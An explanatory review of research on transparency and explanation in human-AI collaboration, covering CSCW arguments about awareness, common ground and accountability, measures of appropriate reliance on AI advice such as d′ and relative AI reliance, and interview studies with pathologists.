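# Transparency and explanation in human-AI collaboration: what research on cooperative work asks for and what the evidence shows

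## What transparency, explanation and appropriate reliance mean, and how reliance is measured

Transparency in human-AI collaboration means making information about an AI system available to the people who use it or are affected by it. This information can include the system's purpose, its limits, the data behind it, its confidence in an answer or the reasons for that answer. Researchers and designers have long expected that people who have such information will trust a system as much as it deserves, follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. To test that expectation, they must decide what counts as an explanation and how to measure whether people use a system's advice well, not only whether they use it.

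Much of the argument for transparency comes from computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), the study of how people work together through technology. The 2026 *Call for Papers* for the field's main conference, also called CSCW, asks for research on technologies that affect cooperation in groups, organisations, communities and networks, in settings from hospitals to crowdsourcing. For most of the field's history, computers connected people, as e-mail and shared documents do, but AI systems can take on semi-autonomous roles themselves. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) traces the field's interest in AI to these roles, which bring the ambiguity and negotiation of working with other people into work with a system. A workshop at CSCW in October 2026, titled "Nobody Did This", dealt with contribution and accountability when AI agents do part of a group's work. The organisers exclude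 studies of a single user working with any number of AI agents from the 2026 conference. CSCW researchers have tested explanations of automated recommendations since 2000, but much of the evidence on one person using one system comes from neighbouring fields, chiefly human-computer interaction and human factors, the study of how people operate machines.

### Transparency, explanation and faithfulness

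Explanation is one kind of transparency. An explanation shows why a system gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. A notice that a program has never processed handwritten records makes the program more transparent but does not explain any of its answers.

*Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the literature as groundwork for AI assistants for pilots and air traffic controllers, and found no single established definition of explainability. The paper quotes the European aviation safety agency's definition, which requires understandable and relevant information on how an application arrives at its results. Other researchers use "interpretability" to mean that users can correctly predict what the system will do. A system can meet the first definition without meeting the second.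 For example, a controller may understand why the system proposed one flight path and still be unable to predict its next proposal.

A more practical distinction is between case-level information, which explains a particular answer, and system-level information, which describes what the system is good and bad at and what it generally bases its answers on. Computer scientists call these local and global explanations. In Theis and colleagues' example of an image classifier, a local method marks a duck's head in one photograph as the area that led to the label "duck", while a global method shows which features the network uses across all pictures. A model card, a short document on how developers trained and tested a model and what they intend it for, is also system-level information.

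Experiments on AI advice use a fairly small stock of forms, most of them at case level.

| Form | What the user sees, for example |
|---|---|
| Highlighted image regions | A heat map glows over the part of a tissue slide that weighed most in the label "tumour" |
| Weighted features | Colours mark the words in a hotel review that pushed the verdict towards "fake", darker for a stronger push |
| Similar examples | Three earlier slides with the same diagnosis appear next to the new one |
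| Counterfactuals | "With a yearly income 4,000 euros higher, the answer would have been yes" |
| Source highlighting | A click on "tumour size: 14 mm" opens the report at the sentence that gives the measurement |
| Confidence scores | "Benign, 82%" |
| Written rationales | "The price is too high because the car has unusual mileage for its age" |

Confidence scores fit the definition of an explanation least well, since they show how likely an answer is to be right but not why. Researchers study them alongside the other types because they are also meant to help a person decide whether to accept a particular answer.

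Some models, such as a short decision tree or a formula with a few weights, need no separate explanation method because people can read them directly. For a neural network, developers usually produce the explanation afterwards with a second procedure, which Theis and colleagues call post-hoc. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind their duck example, passes the prediction backwards through the network to find the parts of the input that contributed to it. LIME, a common method for text, repeatedly removes words from the input, records how the prediction changes and fits a simple model to those changes. The simple model's weights determine how the words are coloured on the screen.

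An explanation produced by a second procedure can be convincing but false, because that procedure can make its own errors. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the output. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) describes image-and-text models that answer questions about an image largely from language patterns and disregard the image. Suppose such a model answers that the banana in a photograph is yellow, and a heat map highlights the banana. The map makes it look as if the model relied on the image, but the model might have given the same answer for a green banana. The paper also notes that post-hoc methods often conflict on the same model and the same case, so a user who sees only one heat map cannot know what another method would have shown. Developers can test for faithfulness, for instance by blanking out the highlighted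 region to see whether the answer changes, but users normally cannot.

Source highlighting is less exposed to this problem. If a model extracts a tumour size of 14 mm and the highlighted sentence in the medical report gives that size, the value is right, whichever passage the model used. The usefulness of highlighting depends on verification cost, the time and effort a person needs to check the output. Information extraction, pulling specified facts out of text into a structured form, often allows an easy check. Image understanding often does not, because a glowing patch on a tissue slide shows a layperson where to look but not what a tumour looks like.

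### Trust and reliance

People who design such displays usually hope to affect trust, and for a long time researchers measured trust and reliance as if they were the same thing. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, separated them. It covers autopilots and industrial control, and it describes two kinds of failure. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. Lee and See use the established terms misuse and disuse for these failures. Research on AI advice usually calls following wrong advice overreliance and rejecting right advice underreliance.

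Earlier writers had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the act of putting oneself in someone's hands. Lee and See distinguished these using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. On their account, "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". Trust is the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and that person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does, and a questionnaire measures only the attitude.

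Trust does not always determine whether people rely on automation. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also matter. People can also rely on advice from a source they do not trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but may still conclude that the adviser's proposal is the best one available.

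Experiments show that trust and reliance can change separately. In 1994 Bauhs and Cooke gave users information about an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice. This brought the users' confidence closer to the system's real reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice, according to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024). Schemmer and colleagues found a change in reliance without a change in trust. They had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. For about half of them, the words that had influenced the verdict were also highlighted. Trust was nearly the same in both groups, at 4.45 on a seven-point scale without the highlighting and 4.40 with it. But people who had first answered wrongly and then received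 correct advice took it in 38.9% of cases with the highlighting, compared with 29.6% without.

Trust still matters. In the same experiment, people who trusted the AI more corrected more of their errors but also gave up more of their right answers. In the data behind *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's questionnaire answers about how far they relied on the AI correlated moderately with how often they followed it (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Participants who used the explanations more tended to report more reliance, while those who used the underlying evidence more tended to report less. These correlations don't show whether looking at evidence makes people warier or wary people look at evidence more. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also cites work in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion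 scrutinised its reasoning less.

Lee and See want people's trust in automation to be well calibrated and to have good resolution, rather than simply to increase. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, and it has good resolution when a large change in capability produces a comparable change in trust. Someone who gives the same middling trust score to a program that is right 60% of the time and to one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Even a person whose trust in a system is well calibrated overall must still decide whether to rely on it in each case. A score on a trust scale therefore cannot show whether someone relied well, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue from their survey of measures in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

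Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Some researchers instead judge reliance by its overall results. Schemmer and colleagues quote an example from earlier work on automation: if a machine is right 99% of the time and the person 50%, it is appropriate always to rely on the machine. They argue that the best policy depends on the kind of error. If the machine's mistakes are random and nobody could spot them, it is best to follow whichever party is better on average. If some mistakes follow a pattern, judging case by case becomes worthwhile because a person may learn to catch them, though an explanation can help only with the mistakes it makes visible.

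### The four outcomes and what accuracy hides

Take a question with two possible answers and a system that recommends one of them. Each decision then ends in one of four ways.

| | Person follows the advice | Person overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Right advice followed; final answer right | Right advice overridden (underreliance); final answer wrong |
| **Advice is wrong** | Wrong advice followed (overreliance); final answer wrong | Wrong advice overridden; final answer right |

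Many experimenters report only accuracy, the share of final answers that are right, which adds up two opposite corners of this table. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show how much this sum can hide, using an example of ten decisions in which the AI is right seven times and a person follows it seven times. If the person follows exactly the seven right recommendations, all ten final answers are right. If the person's three overrides all fall on right recommendations, only four are. The person follows the AI equally often in both cases, but on different decisions.

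Accuracy can also go up even if people have become no better at choosing when to follow the AI. Suppose an AI is right in 75 of 100 two-option cases. Without explanations, a user follows 60 of the 75 right recommendations and 15 of the 25 wrong ones. The user overrides the other 10 wrong ones, so 70 final answers are right. With explanations, the user follows 68 right recommendations and 19 wrong ones, so 74 final answers are right (68 plus 6). An experimenter who looks only at accuracy would see a four-point gain and conclude that the explanations helped the user choose better.

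The user's accuracy can be compared with that of someone who follows the same number of recommendations but picks them at random. Without explanations, the user followed 75 of 100 recommendations, and someone who followed 75 at random would expect to be right 62.5 times. With explanations, the user followed 87, and someone who followed 87 at random would expect to be right 68.5 times. Because the AI is usually right, following it more often adds six correct decisions even when the recommendations are picked at random, but the user gained four. Following every recommendation would have given 75 correct decisions, more than in either condition.

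Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people tell a signal from noise, offers a way to separate the two things. Schoeffer and colleagues mention it as one approach to the detection of AI errors. Its measure of discrimination, d′ (read "d prime"), compares how often a person says yes when the signal is there and how often when it is not. Here "yes" means following the advice, and the signal is that the advice is right:

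d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A person who follows right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero, no matter how much advice they follow. The user without explanations follows 80% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong, which gives a d′ of 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59. With explanations, the shares are 90.7% and 76%, and d′ is 1.32 − 0.71 = 0.61. The user follows more advice, but their ability to tell right advice from wrong hardly changes. If the explanations had led the user to follow 68 right recommendations and only 10 wrong ones, d′ would have risen to 1.57 and the final answers would have been right 83 times, more often than the AI alone.

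Mishra and colleagues found something close to the first pattern when they asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI whose advice was right 75% of the time. Written rationales raised accuracy, but they did so by making people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Showing people that the AI's reading of the photographs agreed with its reading of the specifications had a similar effect, even though the researchers had chosen the cases so that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right.

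### Bringing in the person's first answer

When a person ends up with the right answer that the AI recommended, the four outcomes don't show whether the advice persuaded them or they already had that answer. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to answer twice, before and after seeing the advice. They exclude every case in which the advice confirmed the first answer, because the person's behaviour there doesn't show whether they relied on the AI or on their own judgement. Each of the two remaining kinds of case has its own ratio.

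Relative AI reliance = initial errors that the person corrects by following right advice ÷ all initial errors that met with right advice

Relative self-reliance = initially right answers that the person keeps against wrong advice ÷ all initially right answers that met with wrong advice

If a person's first answer is wrong and the AI's advice is right in 30 cases, and the person switches to the advice in 18 of them, their relative AI reliance is 0.6. If their first answer is right and the advice is wrong in 15 cases, and they keep their answer in 9 of them, their relative self-reliance is 0.6. Perfect reliance would be 1 on both measures, which Schemmer and colleagues regard as a theoretical limit because nobody can detect random errors.

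Calculating these ratios for the 100-case example also requires the user's first answers, given before seeing the advice. Suppose that these are wrong in 30 of the 75 cases where the advice is right, and right in 15 of the 25 cases where the advice is wrong. Suppose also that the user always keeps a first answer that the AI confirms. Without explanations, the user followed 60 right recommendations, of which 45 only confirmed a first answer, so the advice corrected 15 errors. The remaining figures are calculated in the same way.

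| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers right, of 100 | 70 | 74 |
| Share of all recommendations followed | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| d′ | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Relative AI reliance | 15 of 30 = 0.50 | 23 of 30 = 0.77 |
| Relative self-reliance | 10 of 15 = 0.67 | 6 of 15 = 0.40 |

The AI reliance ratio rises while the self-reliance ratio falls, which shows that people are following the AI more. Neither ratio is much use alone, because a person who never changes their mind scores a perfect 1 on self-reliance, and a person who always accepts the AI's advice scores 1 on AI reliance.

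In the hotel-review experiment, people who saw no highlighted words switched to the AI's advice about equally often whether it was right or wrong. They gave up a wrong answer for right advice 29.6% of the time, and a right answer for wrong advice 28.1% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues report the second figure as a relative self-reliance of 71.9% and take it as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree, but the two rates together look more like stubbornness than discernment. With highlighting, people switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time. That is some improvement in discernment, although the rise in switching to right advice only just reached the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.05), and the change in switching to wrong advice was well within chance. People also did barely better than chance at the task.

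The ratios relate to a more demanding standard, complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Schemmer and colleagues treat reliance as appropriate only when the pair reaches this standard. The pair's score is the AI's score plus the right answers the person keeps against wrong advice, minus the initial errors the person keeps despite correct advice. In the example without explanations, the user keeps 10 right answers and 15 errors, so the pair scores five below the AI's 75. With explanations the figures are 6 and 7, and the pair scores one below the AI. The user alone would have had 60 right answers, so in both conditions the pair does better than the user but worse than the AI. In the hotel-review experiment, the pair did not do significantly better than people alone, and the researchers concluded that their participants had not relied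 appropriately.

Two simpler measures are also common, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the system's advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the system's advice. In the example, it rises from 20 of 45 to 32 of 45. Both fractions measure how much people follow the advice, regardless of whether it was right.

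Asking for a first answer changes the task. People may cling to that answer, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this lowered AI reliance in their own study. Having thought the case through, people may also be less inclined to accept wrong advice, so the design can make overreliance look rarer than it would be in practice. Schoeffer and colleagues object that in much real work the advice is on the screen from the start and nobody records an unaided judgement. They prefer to study that arrangement, where researchers can calculate the four outcomes and d′ but not the two ratios. Tejeda and colleagues, whose work they discuss, tried using a statistical model to infer what people would have answered alone.

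Researchers disagree about terms as well as method. For Schemmer and colleagues, overreliance happens in a single case, when a person gives up a right first answer for wrong advice. Schoeffer and colleagues use the word for a general tendency to follow more recommendations than the AI gets right. By their definition, the user with explanations over-relies, because this user follows 87 recommendations when the AI gets 75 right. The user without explanations follows 75 and so does not over-rely, even though 15 of those 75 were wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three sets of terms. When a person starts out wrong and accepts right advice, the outcome is "appropriate reliance" in the oldest set, "correct AI reliance" in the terms of Schemmer and colleagues, and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third set, which describes how far technology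 dominates the people who use it.

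## Theoretical arguments for making AI transparent in cooperative work

Researchers can tell from measures of reliance whether people use an AI's advice well, but not why information about the system should help them. CSCW researchers took most of their reasons for expecting it to help from studies of people working together, and later applied them to AI. Each argument therefore starts with claims about human colleagues, often based on close observation, and extends them to AI mostly by analogy.

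### Awareness and articulation work

Kjeld Schmidt and Liam Bannon argued in 1992 (reprinted in Schmidt 2011, *Cooperative Work and Coordinative Practices*) that people work together because no one person knows enough or can do enough alone. Each person decides partly for themselves, with different methods, skills and motives, so someone has to fit their contributions together. The sociologist Anselm Strauss called this fitting together articulation work. It includes settling who does what and when, and sorting things out when a part arrives late or a procedure doesn't suit the case.

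Heath and Luff (1992), in *Collaboration and control*, studied how staff in the control rooms of the London Underground do this while getting on with their own tasks. A line controller, who manages the trains, sits next to an information assistant, who keeps passengers informed. Each follows the other's work by overhearing and glancing, and makes their own work easy to follow. Schmidt recounts how one operator on the telephone said some details louder and repeated them for colleagues at the next desk. AcaWiki's summary of the pair's 1991 paper, *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, describes a controller who was on the phone and did not react to a crisis on the train line. The assistant glanced rapidly back and forth between the line diagram and a monitor to attract the controller's attention.

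In *Awareness and Coordination in Shared Workspaces*, Dourish and Bellotti (1992) defined awareness as an understanding of what others are doing that provides a context for one's own work. It covers the content of a colleague's contribution and its character, meaning its significance for the group and its goals. They watched four groups of three designers plan an unstaffed post office in ShrEdit, a shared text editor. The designers sat in separate rooms with an audio or video link, and could see one another's text appear but not one another's cursors. Without assigned roles, they moved easily between working alone and together, often because one of them noticed something in another's text. They also complained about what they could not see. The study had no comparison group without a shared view, so it shows how designers used awareness but not how much it helped them.

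Applied to AI, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People whose tasks depend on one another must keep adjusting to what the others do.
2. They can adjust only if they can tell what the others have done, are doing and will probably do next.
3. An AI system that does part of the work is one of those others.
4. The people who work with it therefore need to see what it has done, is doing and will probably do next.

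The second premise is too strong. Schmidt and Bannon point out that much cooperative work happens among people who may not know each other and who rely on schedules, forms and standard procedures. A program that always returns the same fields in the same format, and leaves a field blank when it finds nothing, can fit into such work without anyone watching it. But no procedure covers every case, and people have to work out what happened in the exceptions, so the argument is strongest there. The argument also leaves open what people should see, and Schmidt and Randall (2016) report in their *Preface to the Special Issue on 'Reconsidering Awareness' in CSCW* that the field is nowhere near a consensus on what awareness is.

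Dourish and Bellotti preferred shared feedback, in which the system displays people's actions in the shared document, where others can look if they need to. Some writing systems of the time instead asked authors to describe their changes in a note. Writing the note takes effort that benefits only the others, and the author has to guess what they will need to know and when. By this reasoning, a written rationale next to an AI's answer shares a weakness of the note, because the system selects what the user is told. Source highlighting is closer to shared feedback, since the user finds it in the document and can ignore it.

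### Knowing where a judgement comes from

A second argument in Schmidt and Bannon's essay fits AI advice better than the control-room studies do. A shared database gives people the same records but not the same understanding of them. To interpret a judgement, they need to know who made it, from what perspective and with what interests. Schmidt and Bannon quote an oncologist who receives X-ray readings from all over town. When one radiologist reports a suspected tumour, the oncologist thinks little of it, because that radiologist sees tumours everywhere. When another radiologist at the same hospital reports one, the oncologist takes it very seriously.

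An oncologist working with two radiologists needs a record of how often each raises a false alarm, not an account of how they read X-rays. For an AI, such a record would be system-level information. In interviews, pathologists have made a similar comparison between AI and colleagues. Interests matter too, although for an AI the relevant interests are those of the people behind the system. If a hospital has set a tumour detector to miss as few tumours as possible, the detector will raise many false alarms, and a doctor who does not know about the setting will misread them.

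### Common ground and repair

Seeing a partner's work does not help much if the partner has misunderstood the task. In 1991 the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how people in conversation establish that they understand each other well enough for their current purposes, a process they called grounding. One person says something, and the other shows how they took it with a nod, an answer or a question. Either can then correct a misunderstanding before they go on. The shared knowledge they build up this way is their common ground.

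Suppose a researcher asks a model to extract the tumour size from 500 pathology reports. The researcher means the largest diameter, but the model takes the first measurement in each report. A human assistant might have asked which measurement to use, or said something after ten reports that revealed the mistake. If the model returns only a column of numbers, the researcher cannot tell that it misunderstood. According to the argument from common ground, a system should therefore show how it has understood a task and let people correct that understanding, which a heat map or a list of weighted words does not do.

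Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models in *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, using interviews with 16 designers, developers and AI practitioners at large technology organisations. They distinguish three kinds of interaction by how much shared understanding each supports and by who bears the "repair burden" of finding and correcting misunderstandings.

| Interaction | Typical tasks | Who does the repair |
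|---|---|---|
| One-shot assistance | Summaries, rewriting, boilerplate text | The person, after the output arrives |
| Weak collaboration | Repeated drafting, debugging | Mostly the person, who must guess what went wrong |
| Grounded collaboration | Work in stages, structured review | Both, because the system brings its assumptions into the open |

The practitioners tried to move towards grounded collaboration by narrowing tasks, asking the model to restate its assumptions or uncertainty, and building in ways to undo and revise. Vishwarupe and colleagues find weak collaboration the troublesome case because it looks like a partnership while the person still does nearly all the repair.

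Their framework comes from practitioners' accounts of successful work with a model, and they did not measure whether grounded collaboration produces better work. The assumptions a model restates may also be unfaithful to what it does. It can write that it will use the largest diameter and then use the first measurement, so the researcher still has to check some of the results.

### Accountability and social transparency

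In *Social Translucence* (2000), Thomas Erickson and Wendy Kellogg, then at IBM, linked visibility to accountability. Their example is a door that opens into a corridor and can hit people on the other side. A sign asking people to open it slowly soon stops working, but a glass panel keeps working. People opening the door can see someone on the other side and know they should not hit them. They also know that the other person can see them, so they could not claim ignorance afterwards. Erickson and Kellogg chose "translucence" over "transparency" because visibility has to be balanced against privacy.

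The last step does not carry over to AI. The glass panel works because a person who hit someone would have to answer for it. Nobody can hold a model responsible in that way, so the people who choose the system, set it up and follow its advice have to be accountable. The argument therefore supports making those people's conduct visible rather than the model's workings.

Upol Ehsan, Vera Liao and colleagues proposed something of this kind in 2021 in *Expanding Explainability*. What they call social transparency shows a user how other people have dealt with the AI's advice: who they were, what they did with it, when and why. Their scenario was a salesperson who receives a recommended price from an AI. In a similar case, with a recommended price of 100 euros per licence, the two kinds of information might look like this:

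| | Explanation of the model | Social transparency |
|---|---|---|
| What the salesperson sees | "Customer size and last year's price weighed most" | "In March a regional manager rejected 100 euros and sold at 80, because the customer was about to leave" |
| What it describes | How the model reached its output | What people did with the output, and in what circumstances |
| What it can reveal | That the model gave weight to something irrelevant | Something important that the model had no data on |
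| How it can mislead | The explanation may be unfaithful | The manager may have been wrong |

Social transparency could help reveal errors that a faithful explanation of the model can hide. If the model has no data on whether a customer is about to leave, an accurate list of the factors it used will not show that this one is missing. But someone has to write down the reasons for each decision, which is the burden Dourish and Bellotti identified in author's notes. Managers can also read the notes. Schmidt and Bannon warned that people with conflicting interests will insist on controlling what others learn about their work, and that if a system takes this control away, they will exercise it covertly. A salesperson who knows that a manager reads the log may record a respectable reason instead of the real one.

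### The sociotechnical gap

In 2000, Mark Ackerman gave a general reason to expect such shortfalls. People decide from moment to moment who may know what, and they often leave things vague on purpose, while software needs explicit categories and rules. Ackerman used the term "social-technical gap", now usually "sociotechnical gap", for the distance between what social life requires and what systems can support. He considered understanding this gap the central challenge for CSCW and hoped designers could reduce it with approximations whose shortcomings they know.

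In *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (CSCW 2023), Ehsan and colleagues applied this idea to explanation. They drew on two case studies to develop a method that uses published AI guidelines to chart where a system falls short of its users' needs, then tried it on a third case. An explanation method can calculate which pixels or words influenced an output, but a nurse or a salesperson may need to know whether to act on that output today, with this patient or this customer. If the explanation doesn't meet that need, a more precise heat map will not help. This argument, unlike the previous ones, therefore does not lead to the conclusion that people need more information.

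### Colleagues' minds are opaque too

The control-room staff coordinated well without access to each other's thoughts. They relied on visible conduct, such as a glance or a raised voice, and on their knowledge of the job. Schmidt stresses this knowledge and objects to treating awareness as information that people passively take in. A colleague's glance at the line diagram is meaningful only to someone who knows what could be going wrong on the line. Research on awareness thus supports showing what an AI system has done, which sources it used and what it will do next, but it offers no reason to show users its internal workings.

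Defenders of explanation can reply that people tolerate a colleague's opacity for reasons that do not apply to an AI. Colleagues have had similar training, can answer questions, and can lose their jobs. They also tend to make mistakes that others can anticipate. A radiologist is more likely to miss a faint tumour than an obvious one, whereas an image classifier may fail on an easy image because it came from a different make of scanner. People working with an AI therefore need something to make up for this lack of familiarity, but a record of where the system fails could do that just as well as an explanation of its reasoning.

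A system's internals matter more when its track record is misleading. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise a hospital's label in the corner of its X-rays, and that hospital treats the sickest patients. The classifier will look accurate until another hospital uses it. Inspecting what it relies on could expose the problem earlier, although developers and auditors are better placed to do this than a doctor with a patient waiting.

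When Schmidt and Bannon were writing, office software forced staff through fixed procedures. They argued that users of such software should be able to see its model of the procedure, question the rationale, and change the model or work around it. Such a model consists of rules that staff can read. An office worker can't edit a neural network's weights in the same way, so the nearest equivalent is control over the system's instructions and thresholds, along with the right to override its results.

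### Objections to transparency as an ideal

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford challenged the assumption that people who can see a system will understand it and can then hold someone to account. They describe ten limits of transparency as an ideal. Disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it, and it can harm people whose information it exposes. An organisation can hide what matters in a mass of detail. Transparency can also leave individuals to find and interpret information themselves, and a view of a system at one moment soon goes out of date. Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across systems, at the people and institutions that make them up, as well as inside them.

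These objections weaken the claim that transparency is enough, but not the claim that people need it. They mean that every argument above must also assume that the user has the authority, time and skill to act on what they see. A senior radiologist who can overrule a tumour detector may have all three. A claims clerk who has two minutes per case and needs a supervisor's approval for every override lacks the time and authority, however good the explanation is. Social transparency partly answers the call to look across systems, since it shows the people around the model, but it does not give the clerk any more power.

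Another objection is that the debate has reduced transparency to explanation. *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities* applies the term to the whole process of developing and using AI, including data governance. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* adds that explaining a system does not strictly require transparency about it. LIME, for example, explains models without access to their internals.

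The wider definition better fits the needs of the oncologist and the clerk, but it makes a general claim such as "transparency improves reliance" almost impossible to test. A model card and a heat map are both forms of transparency, but one might make people more cautious and the other more trusting, so experimenters have to test each form separately. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* also warns that a high degree of transparency can cause confusion.

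### Whether "collaboration" is the right word

Most of these arguments treat the AI as some kind of partner. The organisers of a 2020 panel on human-AI collaboration argued that partnership takes more than interaction. They wrote that collaboration involves mutual understanding of goals, managing tasks together before the need arises, and tracking shared progress. By this standard, a program that labels a slide and waits for the next one interacts with its user but does not collaborate. The organisers concluded that algorithm researchers should build the CSCW perspective into their work from the start, so that AI could become a collaborator.

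In *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* (2023), Advait Sarkar rejects collaboration with AI as a goal. Sarkar argues that the collaboration metaphor is misleading and credits the machine with the labour of the people behind it, many of them poorly treated workers in the Global South. Calling AI a tool or instrument would be more accurate and fairer. Schmidt and Bannon's definition of cooperative work, as several persons working together to produce a product or service, supports a similar view. Under this definition, the AI is not a party to the cooperation, but the annotators who labelled its data and the staff who set its thresholds may be.

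If Sarkar is right, the awareness argument loses its third premise, that the AI is one of the others, but other reasons for transparency remain. People need to know how accurate their instruments are and when they fail, and Lee and See's account of trust in automation does not depend on the machine being a colleague. The argument from common ground also survives in a reduced form, because a user can misdirect a tool and needs some sign that this has happened. The tool metaphor does remove the expectation that a system will notice a misunderstanding and raise it, which is the part of the repair burden that Vishwarupe and colleagues want systems to take on.

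The words "team" and "collaboration" also make these arguments harder to test. In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 86 papers on human-AI teaming in full. Of the 27 that studied one person with one AI, 14 used the vocabulary of teams or collaboration, as did 20 of the 23 that studied several people working as peers. Findings about one person's reliance on advice can therefore be mistaken for findings about how a group coordinates. Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output, and without that information readers cannot tell whether the people in a study could follow one another's use of the AI.

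## Interviews and design studies: what people ask to know about an AI system

Much of the case for transparency in cooperative work rests on an analogy with human colleagues. Researchers also ask people directly what they want to know about an AI system, by interviewing them, showing them prototypes, or having them think aloud while they work. These studies have only 2 to 22 participants in each round, so they show what people want to know and why, but not how common each wish is.

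### A bank of questions

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists who worked on AI products. To prompt discussion, they used a question bank, a list of questions users might ask about an AI. They wrote it with existing explanation algorithms in mind. The bank has nine categories, and the table illustrates each with a question a doctor might ask about a program that grades prostate cancer from images of tissue.

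| Category | Example question | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which hospitals did the training slides come from? | The whole system |
| Output | Does it give a grade or only mark suspicious areas? | The whole system |
| Performance | How often does it miss a tumour? | The whole system |
| How | What does it generally base a grade on? | The whole system |
| Why | Why did it give this slide grade 2? | One answer |
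| Why not | Why didn't it give this slide grade 1? | One answer |
| What if | What would it answer if the stain were darker? | One answer |
| How to be that | What would have to be different for it to answer grade 1? | One answer |
| How to still be this | How much could the slide change and still get grade 2? | One answer |

Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, turned this approach into a procedure. Designers start from users' questions, choose explanation techniques from a guide that matches techniques to questions, and evaluate the finished display against the same questions. The researchers tried the procedure on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

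The question bank reflects what designers expect users to ask and what algorithms can answer, which may differ from what users want to know. Theis and colleagues screened 236 articles, analysed 48 and concluded that developers need information about a model's internal operations, while end users need information about its results or behaviour. They also found that telling people about a system's limits and possible failures can increase acceptance and trust, though neither is the same as appropriate reliance.

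### Clinicians meeting a new system

Pathologists diagnose disease from tissue samples and often ask each other for a second opinion. In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer. As well as the reasons for particular predictions, the pathologists wanted to know, before using the system, its strengths and limits, what its developers had optimised it for, and its "point of view", such as whether it tends to grade cancers severely or leniently. They compared this with what they know about colleagues they consult, such as the standards a colleague applies and how well these fit their own diagnostic habits. The oncologist in Schmidt and Bannon's essay, who took one radiologist's alarms more seriously than another's, relied on the same kind of knowledge.

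This information was difficult to supply. In *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) describe how they wrote an introduction to the system for 20 pathologists. The pathologists were about to grade 240 prostate biopsies for a study published as *Evaluation of the Use of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Pathologist Assessment* (Steiner, Nagpal and colleagues, 2020).

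The team found that standard performance measures, such as precision (the share of the model's positive findings that are right) and recall (the share of actual cancers that it finds), did not help pathologists much. Pathologists could not use these figures to decide when to rely on the model, partly because they did not know how their own errors compared with the model's. The engineers had begun to compare the two and found that the model was especially good at telling grade group 1 from grade group 2, a more severe cancer. The team therefore advised pathologists who were hesitating between the two groups to consider the model's answer carefully if it was grade group 1, because they might be about to grade too high. In a survey after the study, many pathologists called this the most valuable part of the introduction.

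Some of the information the pathologists wanted did not exist yet. They asked how the model performed on tissue that doctors find difficult, such as crushed samples, but the developers had labelled their data only by cancer grade. The developers later added labels for the difficult types, mainly to improve the model, and could then also report its performance on them. Other knowledge was scattered among the engineers. For example, the model sometimes marked half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy, a mistake no pathologist would make. Nobody had kept a list of such errors, so the team had to collect them from colleagues.

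Engineers also needed help describing the system. When the team asked what the model takes as input, one engineer answered "images and metadata". The team then asked what information a doctor would normally consider that the model lacks, and learned that the developers had not trained it on how the disease progresses over time.

The pathologists' questions about what the model was optimised for led its developers to change it. The pathologists worried more about missed tumours than about false alarms, because they could review and dismiss a false alarm, but nothing would alert them to a missed tumour. The developers had not optimised the model for this preference, so they adjusted it to miss fewer tumours.

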